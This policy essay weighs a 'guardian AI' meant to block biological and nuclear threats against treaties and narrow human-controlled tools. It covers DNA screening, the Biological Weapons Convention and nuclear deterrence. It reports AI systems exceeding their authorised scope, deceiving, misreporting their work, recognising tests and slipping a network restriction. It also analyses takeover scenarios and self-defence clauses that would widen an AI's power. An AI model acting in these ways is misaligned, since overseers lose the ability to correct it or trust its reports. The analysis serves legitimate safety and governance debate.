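In the pathogen case, the narrow mandate covers what matters most, since the guardian can stop anyone from making or releasing the virus. But the AI that helped one group can help another the next day. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the guardian. After 100 attempts, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one has succeeded. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI that learned why one design failed could improve the next. Shutting down the AI would end the attempts, but under the split that task falls to governments, and the guardian has to keep blocking attempts until they finish it.

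The attack on the sensors is harder for the split to handle. If an AI feeds false pictures to the system that watches a laboratory, no pathogen or missile is involved, so a literal reading of the mandate gives the guardian no authority to respond. By the time a listed threat appears, the guardian may be unable to detect it. Almost any workable mandate would therefore have to let the guardian protect its own equipment.

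A narrow mandate gives no protection against an AI that takes power through money, persuasion or control of a government's computer systems, because that AI may never need biological or nuclear weapons. If it gains influence over enough governments, it could also have them lawfully rewrite the guardian's mandate or retire the guardian. The guardian would even block people who tried to fight back against the AI with nuclear weapons.

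Even a guardian with a wide mandate might fail if it judged only what AI systems did. A commenter under Neyman's post writes that two catastrophes, a gradual loss of human influence and propaganda by AI, seem possible even with a night watchman in place, and that the night watchman would find it hard to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate. Controlling training avoids some of that difficulty, because the night watchman could prevent people from building an AI strong enough to take over without judging each of the AI's arguments. Controlling training wouldn't help if many permitted systems, none of them especially powerful, slowly took over the work of governments and companies.

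### Blocking the attack, whoever planned it

A defender of the narrow mandate can reply that even a very good design for a virus harms nobody until someone makes the virus. An attacker has to order DNA or run laboratory equipment, and a missile has to leave its launch site. The guardian can intervene at those steps whether a person or an AI planned the attack.

Nielsen considers a similar reply to his own argument and calls it the best one available to sceptics. The reply is that societies can control the equipment for making DNA, screen genetic sequences and use the police and intelligence agencies, and that they will have superintelligence to help them. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but says that over a longer period it assumes AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives",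 that the atomic bomb would never go off.

A guardian AI would address part of that worry, since it could adapt faster than a ministry. The trial of novices also offers some evidence that the physical work still gives a guardian time to intervene, because most participants failed even with a working laboratory and eight weeks to use it.

Automation could shorten that time. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model made errors in the robot's programming language but fixed them in one round after seeing the error messages. All three experiments then produced the right DNA. But joining DNA is one of many steps in making a pathogen, and a guardian could watch laboratory robots as well as people.

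The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, Hindustan Times reports. RAND favours several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse. This supports the view that somebody has to act before an attacker reaches the laboratory, but it doesn't show who should. The split between treaties and the AI gives that early work to governments.

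### How a self-defence clause widens the mandate

The guardian can block attacks at the laboratory or launch site only while it still works, so its designers would probably add a *self-defence clause*, a rule that lets it act against anything that threatens its ability to do its job. Such a rule can cover a lot. Neyman's proposal treats policing AI as a form of self-defence. His example of an action that would leave the night watchman unable to protect the world is building a comparably powerful superintelligence that isn't aligned to it.

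If the split's guardian had the same rule, it might first use the rule to cut off an AI that was attacking its sensors. But a stronger AI could win such a fight within minutes, so the guardian would have reason to act as soon as it saw preparations for an attack. An AI that could hide its preparations would be even more dangerous, so the guardian might come to treat the ability to attack as enough of a threat to act on. Since people can copy a finished model, the safest time to intervene would be before training ended. The guardian would then be deciding which AI systems people may train, even though nobody had added AI to its list of threats.

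The same reasoning would apply to people. A parliament that cut the guardian's access to medical records would make it worse at detecting outbreaks. A government that built a successor would be creating an AI that could defeat the current guardian. A broad self-defence clause would therefore remove one of the split's main attractions, that governments can replace the guardian without its permission.

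Designers could write a narrower clause that lets the guardian disconnect an attacker from the guardian's systems, switch to backup sensors and alert governments, but forbids it to enter a data centre, delete a model or act against an AI only because of its capability. Governments would then have to deal with the attacking AI. This version preserves the split and should work against an attacker no stronger than the guardian. A much stronger attacker might defeat the guardian at once, and the guardian would have had no authority to stop that AI from becoming so strong. The narrower clause is enough only if the treaty keeps rivals weaker than the guardian.

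### Whether governments could stop rival AI themselves

The remaining premise in the argument for a wide mandate is that human institutions will fail to restrain AI. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, give some reasons to believe it. They write that AI models are developing much faster than the institutions that guard against nuclear war and biological catastrophe. AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, and have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. But Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which developers and security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. They think the institutions are slow but can be improved, which is a weaker claim than the premise that they will fail.

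The stronger claim, that governments can't restrain AI at all, would also rule out the night watchman. Neyman's route requires the United States and China to agree on a text, open their training to inspection and refrain from building a rival in the meantime. Governments that could do this could probably also run an AI treaty for a while. Another commenter, who imagines a council of AIs and human overseers in this role, expects its founding powers to be tempted to evade it and race for a decisive advantage. The council would have to watch its founders constantly, which the commenter doubts would be stable in the long term.

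The same commenter points out that a country with a temporary lead could avoid the problem by launching a guardian without anyone's consent. But other countries would then see the guardian as a weapon.

A better answer from Neyman's supporters is that their plan needs governments to cooperate for a shorter time. Once the night watchman is running, it enforces the limit on rival AI without their help, even if relations between the great powers collapse. Under the split, governments have to keep finding and stopping violations for as long as rival AI remains dangerous. If they could do that for five years but not for fifty, the night watchman would protect them for longer, but they would have only those five years to make sure they built it correctly.

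## The case for treaties and narrow tools without any guardian AI

People who want no guardian doubt that a few years would be enough to build one correctly. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, and to deal with other dangers using AI that stays under human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case for the halt. Anthony Aguirre makes the case for limited AI in the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep The Future Human*. Both works argue against superintelligence in general, so applying their arguments to a guardian with a narrow mandate requires some inference.

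### Why the MIRI team wants a halt

The MIRI team thinks humanity could probably survive most of the harm that AI might do, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. The exception is AI that could permanently take power away from people, because nobody would get a second chance to control it.

The team doesn't expect developers to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the aims its makers intend) before somebody builds superintelligence. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and engineers can't edit those numbers to give the AI a chosen goal. They also can't say for certain why it made a choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training. Companies haven't solved easier problems either. Users still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users.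 Harder problems may appear only in AI so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

The argument doesn't require disaster to be likely. The team cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, but the team points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

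Some critics of a long halt suggest that early AI could do the alignment research. The team answers that early AI may be unable to solve the problem, and that AI strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. A guardian AI poses the same difficulty, because it must be strong enough to stop a determined attacker before anyone knows how to make such a strong AI safe.

Other critics would wait and pause AI development later. The team replies that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop a dangerous ability, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Such a model may be close. The draft treaty aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and judged it the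 company's first public model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. "High" is below OpenAI's "Critical" level and doesn't mean that the model can replace researchers. But a treaty signed now might need the more intrusive controls that the team hoped to avoid.

The team's case is weaker against biological threats that already exist. The team accepts that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. A halt would keep future AI from making such weapons easier to build, but models already released openly would stay in circulation, and the team accepts that governments can't prevent people from using them. Opponents of a guardian therefore need some other protection against pathogens.

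### Tools that people control

Aguirre judges an AI by its autonomy, generality and capability. He would forbid systems that combine high levels of all three, including superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. He calls the rest Tool AI. AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but can only play Go, while a small language model is general but not very capable. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that tools are harmless.

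For Aguirre, strict control means that people make the important decisions themselves. When an AI acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. They should give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proof can provide some of these guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he calls the plan to extend this to AI very ambitious.

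A guardian with standing authority could not meet this standard, because it decides for itself when to intervene. It would also be hard to prove the guardian safe. Somebody might prove that a switch cuts its power, but nobody could prove that it will never mistake a vaccine laboratory for a weapons laboratory, because nobody has a mathematical definition of preparing a biological attack.

If people relied only on narrow tools, some software might hold suspicious DNA orders until a person had reviewed them, and other programs might help researchers design vaccines. Neither would have the authority to raid a laboratory. Aguirre admits that medicine would advance more slowly than it might with AGI, and considers this a real drawback. He still prefers to wait, because people can build stronger AI later if they learn how to do it safely.

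Aguirre is less sure that people can manage powerful tools. When he asks whether they can, his answer is "a clear...maybe". The risk closest to the guardian's work is that someone who wants a chemical weapon could use an AI in place of the team of chemists they would have to hire today. Aguirre thinks improved safeguards may prevent this if developers don't release powerful models for anyone to modify. He also assumes that tools stay about as capable as the best AI of 2025, when he was writing. That assumption is already out of date, since OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Even so, Aguirre finds it hard to see how more powerful AI systems would help, except by "putting them in charge and hoping for the best".

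### The exemption problem

A guardian strong enough to outmatch any attacker would probably need an exemption from the compute cap. The MIRI team's draft lets its technical body approve training above the cap for purposes the body considers safe, such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. A guardian for biology might qualify. But the draft also bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A guardian able to overpower a nuclear state might fit that definition however well it behaved. The exception for training wouldn't lift the ban, so governments would have to rewrite the treaty's central promise.

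An exemption would also preserve skills that make the treaty easier to break. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, and the draft treaty would keep them away from the dangerous parts. A guardian project would pay some of the best of them to do that work, and a government that later left the treaty could start from their methods. Other countries might also resent the double standard. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar one, with one rule for the recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else. The team notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The team thinks the world can't risk even one such failure with superintelligence.

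Governments could avoid the exemption by keeping the guardian's training compute below the cap. The draft sets the cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. A guardian at that level could probably screen DNA orders, but an illegal AI trained with a hundred times as much compute would probably defeat it. Designers might do better by adapting a model built before the treaty, since the draft allows further training of such models using up to a tenth of the cap. That guardian could be much more capable than anything newly trained under the treaty, but it would inherit the original model's faults, and an attacker with a similar model might match it.

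The United States and China could instead build one exempt guardian together. The draft already requires inspectors from both countries to approve the larger permitted training runs in person. The team doesn't rule out joint development forever, since it suggests that a globally monitored AI project could be one of the conditions for lifting the halt. But inspectors who check the code and data can't confirm that the finished guardian will behave as promised. The team says nobody can confidently predict even what a new AI will be able to do. Joint control would also give each country a veto over repairs, so the United States could block a correction if the guardian kept mistaking Chinese vaccine research for an attack.

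Neyman's fallback of two national guardians, each watching the other's country, requires less trust in a shared machine. But it needs two treaty exemptions and gives them to the countries most likely to race. Each government would want a guardian at least as strong as the other's, so the treaty would need a separate limit for guardians and a way to check it. To restrain each other, the guardians would also need authority to act against a powerful AI, which the guardian in the split proposal doesn't have. If both teams use similar training methods, the guardians may share a hidden fault.

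Only a weak guardian avoids the exemption altogether. If it also leaves the decisions to people, it hardly differs from one of Aguirre's tools.

### Whether a safe guardian is easier to build than a safe superintelligence

An exemption would let governments build the guardian, but they would still have to make it safe. According to a summary on the website GreaterWrong, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion* that programming a safe "Nanny AI" would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals are good for people.

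Goertzel's requirements for the Nanny would be nearly as hard to meet as those for a Friendly AI. The Nanny must resist changes to its goals but consider objections from people who think it has misinterpreted those goals, so it has to distinguish legitimate corrections from attempts to hijack it. It must also avoid acting against humanity's "extrapolated desires", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and nobody knows how to work those out. Finally, it must hand over control on schedule, even if keeping control would serve its goals better. Builders who could meet these requirements would be close to a Friendly AI already and would gain little from a Nanny. If they built one without meeting them, they would be giving power to an unsafe machine.

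According to GreaterWrong, Goertzel answers that a Nanny, despite its own risks, may be a necessary evil to prevent disasters from other technology. That would make the risk more worth taking, but it wouldn't make the Nanny easier to build safely. His defence only partly supports the split, because the split relies on treaties to hold back AI, and Goertzel doesn't assume they can. If they can, the guardian is necessary only against pathogens and nuclear weapons, so only those dangers can justify its risks.

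A narrow mandate removes part of the difficulty, because a guardian that only has to stop biological attacks doesn't need a complete account of what is good for people. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe a machine with a broader mandate, which is supposed to satisfy human preferences and does so by altering people's brains to make them easier to please. The makers of a narrow guardian still have to ensure that it accepts correction and applies its instructions sensibly in untested situations. If they simply told it to minimise the chance of an engineered epidemic, it might try to close every biology laboratory.

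### Whether current AI stays within its instructions

A narrow mandate is useful only if the guardian keeps to it. AI companies now run similar tests of whether an AI agent takes only the actions its user has authorised. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model did badly on such tests. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services even when that was unsafe.

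The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A guardian's makers would have a more severe version of this problem, because their system must keep going when a clever attacker obstructs it but stop when it reaches a legal limit on its own power.

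Results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on the test. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said the model was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products. Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

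The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, then ranked the two models the other way round. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than its predecessor, Sol, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, even though Astra never exceeded its scope in the company's test. The institute stressed that these were simulations and that it attacked no real systems.

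Despite these results, it may still be possible to build a guardian that keeps to its mandate. Companies train these general-purpose agents to finish work for customers, whereas a guardian's makers could spend years on testing, give it fewer tools and physically limit what it controls. OpenAI also found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour, which may work. News reports describe what the model did wrong but not how often, so outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was.

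The results do count against trusting a new version just because the last one behaved well. A guardian would need updates as threats changed, and its makers would have to show again each time that it was reliable. Testing may also become less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the parts of OpenAI's card that Mowshowitz quotes. But it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. An AI that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, and a government would find it hard to stage a convincing nuclear crisis.

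Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. The makers of a guardian AI couldn't isolate it in this way once it is in use, because it has to watch the world and act in it.

### Slow people and fast attacks

Supporters of a guardian reply that advisory tools leave the response to people, who may be too slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that automated systems sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can react, as when rapid automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. An attacker using such a system might finish before officials had read the warning. Aguirre himself describes present governments as slow to respond and often captured by special interests, though he hopes AI tools can help improve them.

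An incident at OpenAI shows that a timely warning can still be followed by a slow response. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had intended it to work offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

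A delay of a few hours would rarely matter while somebody was still trying to make a pathogen, because that takes much longer. A tool could also hold suspicious DNA orders by default, so a slow review would delay the customer instead of helping an attacker. Advice is much less useful in the minutes after an order to launch nuclear missiles. The need for speed therefore supports a guardian AI mainly against nuclear attack, where the guardian would need the most power and be hardest to fit within a treaty.

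Speed also makes a guardian's mistakes harder to stop. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people. If a guardian mistook a missile test for an attack, it could disable a country's nuclear forces before anyone had time to correct it.

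## What blocking biological and nuclear threats would require

The power a guardian AI needs depends on the attacker as well as the weapon. The AI might stop a terrorist group by cancelling a DNA order and calling the police. Those steps would do little against a government that runs its own laboratories and keeps nuclear missiles at sea.

Biological threats are easier to block than nuclear ones. An attacker has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain its genetic material, grow enough of the pathogen and release it, and then the disease has to spread. People already try to intervene at each stage, so a guardian is worth its risks only if it adds something to their work.

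### Designing a pathogen and ordering its DNA

Outsiders can see little of the design work, because it can be done on a private computer. In 2026 Samuel King and colleagues reported using AI models trained on millions of natural genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon* includes the study's abstract and a warning from Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke that no governance yet exists to steer this ability safely.

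AI developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and funders can refuse to pay for dangerous research. A US policy of July 2026 relies on funders. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, says in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. The policy affects people who need a grant or a university post. A guardian would have to inspect private computers and the biological models on them to see what everyone else was designing. That is close to the supervision of AI that the split rules out, so most of the guardian's work would start when somebody tries to turn a design into DNA.

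Many DNA suppliers screen orders against databases of sequences. When an order matches, a careful supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, an executive at one of the suppliers, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He complains that a firm that skips the checks may win business from firms that do them. He also expects the checks to become less reliable, because AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database, and can help someone split a design into parts that look harmless separately.

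The US government had planned to deal with the first of these problems on 13 October 2026, when its existing framework would start to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared eleven days before the deadline. About three weeks after the deadline, the government replaced the framework.

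NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will check the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

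The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory. Except during limited offline use, a machine must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises their comments to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt worries about orders that fall below the 50-nucleotide threshold and buyers who spread their purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall notes that the rules miss the many benchtop machines already in use, as well as ways of altering existing DNA. Drew Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. The rules take full effect only in October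 2027 and don't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. In June, scientists and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

American rules could still lead foreign suppliers to screen without any treaty, because, as Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, they may want to keep their access to the US market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, nearly a fifth of suppliers might not screen at all, and an attacker needs only one of them.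 Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave attackers unsure which supplier to try.

A guardian could improve on this system by comparing orders across suppliers and predicting what an unfamiliar sequence is likely to do. It would need access to the orders, perhaps in encrypted form, and the power to put suspicious ones on hold. A shared screening service with human reviewers could have the same powers. Better AI would help most at the ordering stage, but this stage gives little reason to grant an AI standing authority.

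### Production, release and spread

Someone who is already growing a pathogen is harder to find, because the equipment also has ordinary uses. Governments license laboratories that hold listed pathogens, control exports of some equipment, and rely on police, intelligence agencies and worried colleagues to notice what these rules miss.

An AI could combine purchases, shipping records and published research to identify laboratories for inspectors to visit. Many of the laboratories it flagged would be innocent, because weapons work is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories out of 10,000 are making weapons. A system that recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Inspectors could clear the innocent ones by visiting them, but a guardian that closed every laboratory it flagged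 would shut more than 20 legitimate ones for each one making weapons.

The release leaves very little time to respond. BioWatch, a US network of air samplers that began operating in 2003, depends on laboratory tests of its filters, so a warning can come 12 to 36 hours after an attack. That may be early enough to treat people but not to keep them from inhaling the agent. A guardian with instant sensors would still need police or robots close enough to stop the attacker.

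If a contagious agent gets out, the next task is to detect it. Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect. Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater, or in swabs from travellers, can also reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Early detection matters a great deal. If one person in 1,000 is infected and infections double every three days, about one in 40 will be infected two weeks later.

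AI may help here, though the published evidence is thin. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports a claim by the company Radical Numerics that its own model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* says the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former senior US policymakers, recommends that the government invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, treatment development and tracing attacks to their source.

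A government may decide not to cause an outbreak if it expects investigators to trace its source, but the threat of being caught would do much less to deter a cult whose members expect to die.

Once a disease is spreading, a guardian can't block the attack in any ordinary sense. It could design a vaccine, but people would have to test, manufacture and distribute it. In the Covid-19 pandemic, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. An international programme, the 100 Days Mission, aims to cut this to about three months. Until a vaccine arrives, people have to slow the disease with masks, clean air and isolation, and a guardian would need authority over everyday life to impose isolation.

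Some experts think an attack is unlikely to get this far. James Lewis argues in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, difficult to use, and may infect the attacker's own side. AI can improve the weapons, he writes, but doesn't remove these disadvantages. The disadvantages give most governments a good reason to avoid contagious weapons, but they are less reassuring about the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own destruction.

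### A convention without inspectors

A government can exempt its own laboratories from all of these controls. The international rule against biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which binds 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Chemical weapons and civil nuclear material each have an international agency with inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such agency, although the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

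Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add compliance checks to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that the discussion has hardly moved since, and that a growing number of experts think true verification may be impossible because legitimate work and weapons work look so similar.

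The United States appeared to change its position on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* gives a less favourable assessment, noting that Trump spent under two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House published no plan.

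American officials said more in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event alongside a meeting of the convention's members. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than the president's promise. He didn't mention AI when he discussed verification itself at the end of his speech. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would prepare AI for verification or show that it worked.

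Little had come of the proposal by December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a design for the system. The convention's members have continued their own talks. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that their working group made progress in August on a body to review new science, but that members still disagreed deeply about controlling the transfer of biological materials. The group then had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations on compliance, verification and other subjects for a conference in 2027.

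Fluegel supports using the president's interest to strengthen the convention, but says no expert sees a way for AI alone to close the verification gap. Even an AI that analyses declarations perfectly can't see inside a laboratory if the government keeps out both inspectors and sensors.

Governments could also refuse entry to a guardian meant to stop state weapons programmes, and it could then work there only by forcing its way in. If the government had nuclear weapons, this would risk a nuclear war, so the guardian would first have to be able to stop that government's missiles.

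### Nuclear material, theft and false alarms

"Blocking nuclear threats" covers four jobs: finding illicit material, preventing theft, preventing a mistaken launch, and stopping a launch that a nuclear state has deliberately ordered. They require very different amounts of power.

Finding illicit nuclear material is the easiest part. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb usually takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build weapons, and many borders have radiation detectors. Small amounts in transit are harder to find, since enriched uranium gives off little radiation. AI could help analysts spot a hidden plant by connecting satellite pictures with trade records. Inspectors and police could act on the findings, so the AI would need access to data but no weapons of its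 own.

To prevent theft, the guardian would need access to some of the world's most secret places. Guards, locks and accounting already protect weapons and bomb material, but they sometimes fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them across the country, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half.

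A guardian that watched every store and vehicle might have caught both failures. But it would also hold a record of where each country keeps its weapons, which a rival could steal and use to plan an attack. States could reduce this danger by running separate systems at home, each able to sound an alarm or lock a door but unable to send locations abroad. Each state would then have a national security system under its own government's control, rather than a guardian with authority over governments.

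The third job is to catch false alarms. In 1979 data from a training exercise got into the computers of the North American air defence command, which briefly showed a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered it.

An AI that compared data from satellites, radar and seismic sensors might help someone in Petrov's position judge whether a missile warning is real. Governments could share such a system. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but they never opened it. A shared AI would face the political obstacles that stopped the centre, and governments would also worry that it could itself produce a false alarm.

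How much power this takes depends on whether the AI can only advise or can also block a launch. If it tells a president that a warning looks false, the president can ignore it. If it can hold back a launch until it agrees that the attack is real, the country has to trust that it won't wait too long. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI that only advises would fit that commitment, but one that can refuse an order would be hard to reconcile with it.

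### Stopping a deliberate launch

The fourth job differs from the others because the state that owns the weapons wants to use them. The guardian would have to stop the launch either with the state's prior consent or against its will.

Blocking nuclear threats by force would mean dealing with the world's entire nuclear arsenal. SIPRI estimated that nine states had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025. About 9,600 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others were awaiting dismantlement.

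| State | Warheads, January 2025 | Main ways of surviving a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | Submarines and mobile missiles |
| United States | 5,177 | Submarines |
| China | 600 | Mobile missiles and submarines |
| France | 290 | Submarines |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 180 | Mobile missiles and a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | Mobile missiles |
| Israel | 90 | Not officially disclosed |
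| North Korea | 50 | Mobile missiles |

The right-hand column matters most for a guardian. A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on it, because a government that expects retaliation has little to gain by striking first. States therefore design these forces to keep working after an enemy has destroyed everything it could find. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969. The submarine's commander carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if an attack has destroyed the government.

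To stop a deliberate launch, the guardian has to defeat these forces. It might find and disable the submarines before they fire, break the chain of command, or shoot down the missiles. Any of these methods would have to be very reliable. Suppose a single submarine fires 20 missiles with four warheads each, and the guardian has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. If the chances are independent, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one of the 80 gets through. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the guardian would need about a 99.94 per cent chance of stopping each one. In practice, the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a submarine that the guardian hadn't found could fire everything it carried.

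Researchers disagree about how close technology is to making it possible to block nuclear threats. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that accurate missiles and better sensors have already made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make them even easier to find by searching sonar recordings and satellite images for patterns that people miss.

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist (2023) replies that AI can help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side searching for them. A state could use it to design decoys and feed false data to the enemy's sensors. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) also doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to be very confident, without a realistic rehearsal, that it could deal with every part of an arsenal at once. The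 defender could also respond by adding weapons or changing how it hides them.

These doubts are strongest for AI that improves today's methods. A superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of, but it would still need sensors in the ocean and weapons within reach of their targets, and governments could watch those being built. The fourth job would therefore be realistic only if the guardian were very far ahead of every state in equipment as well as intelligence.

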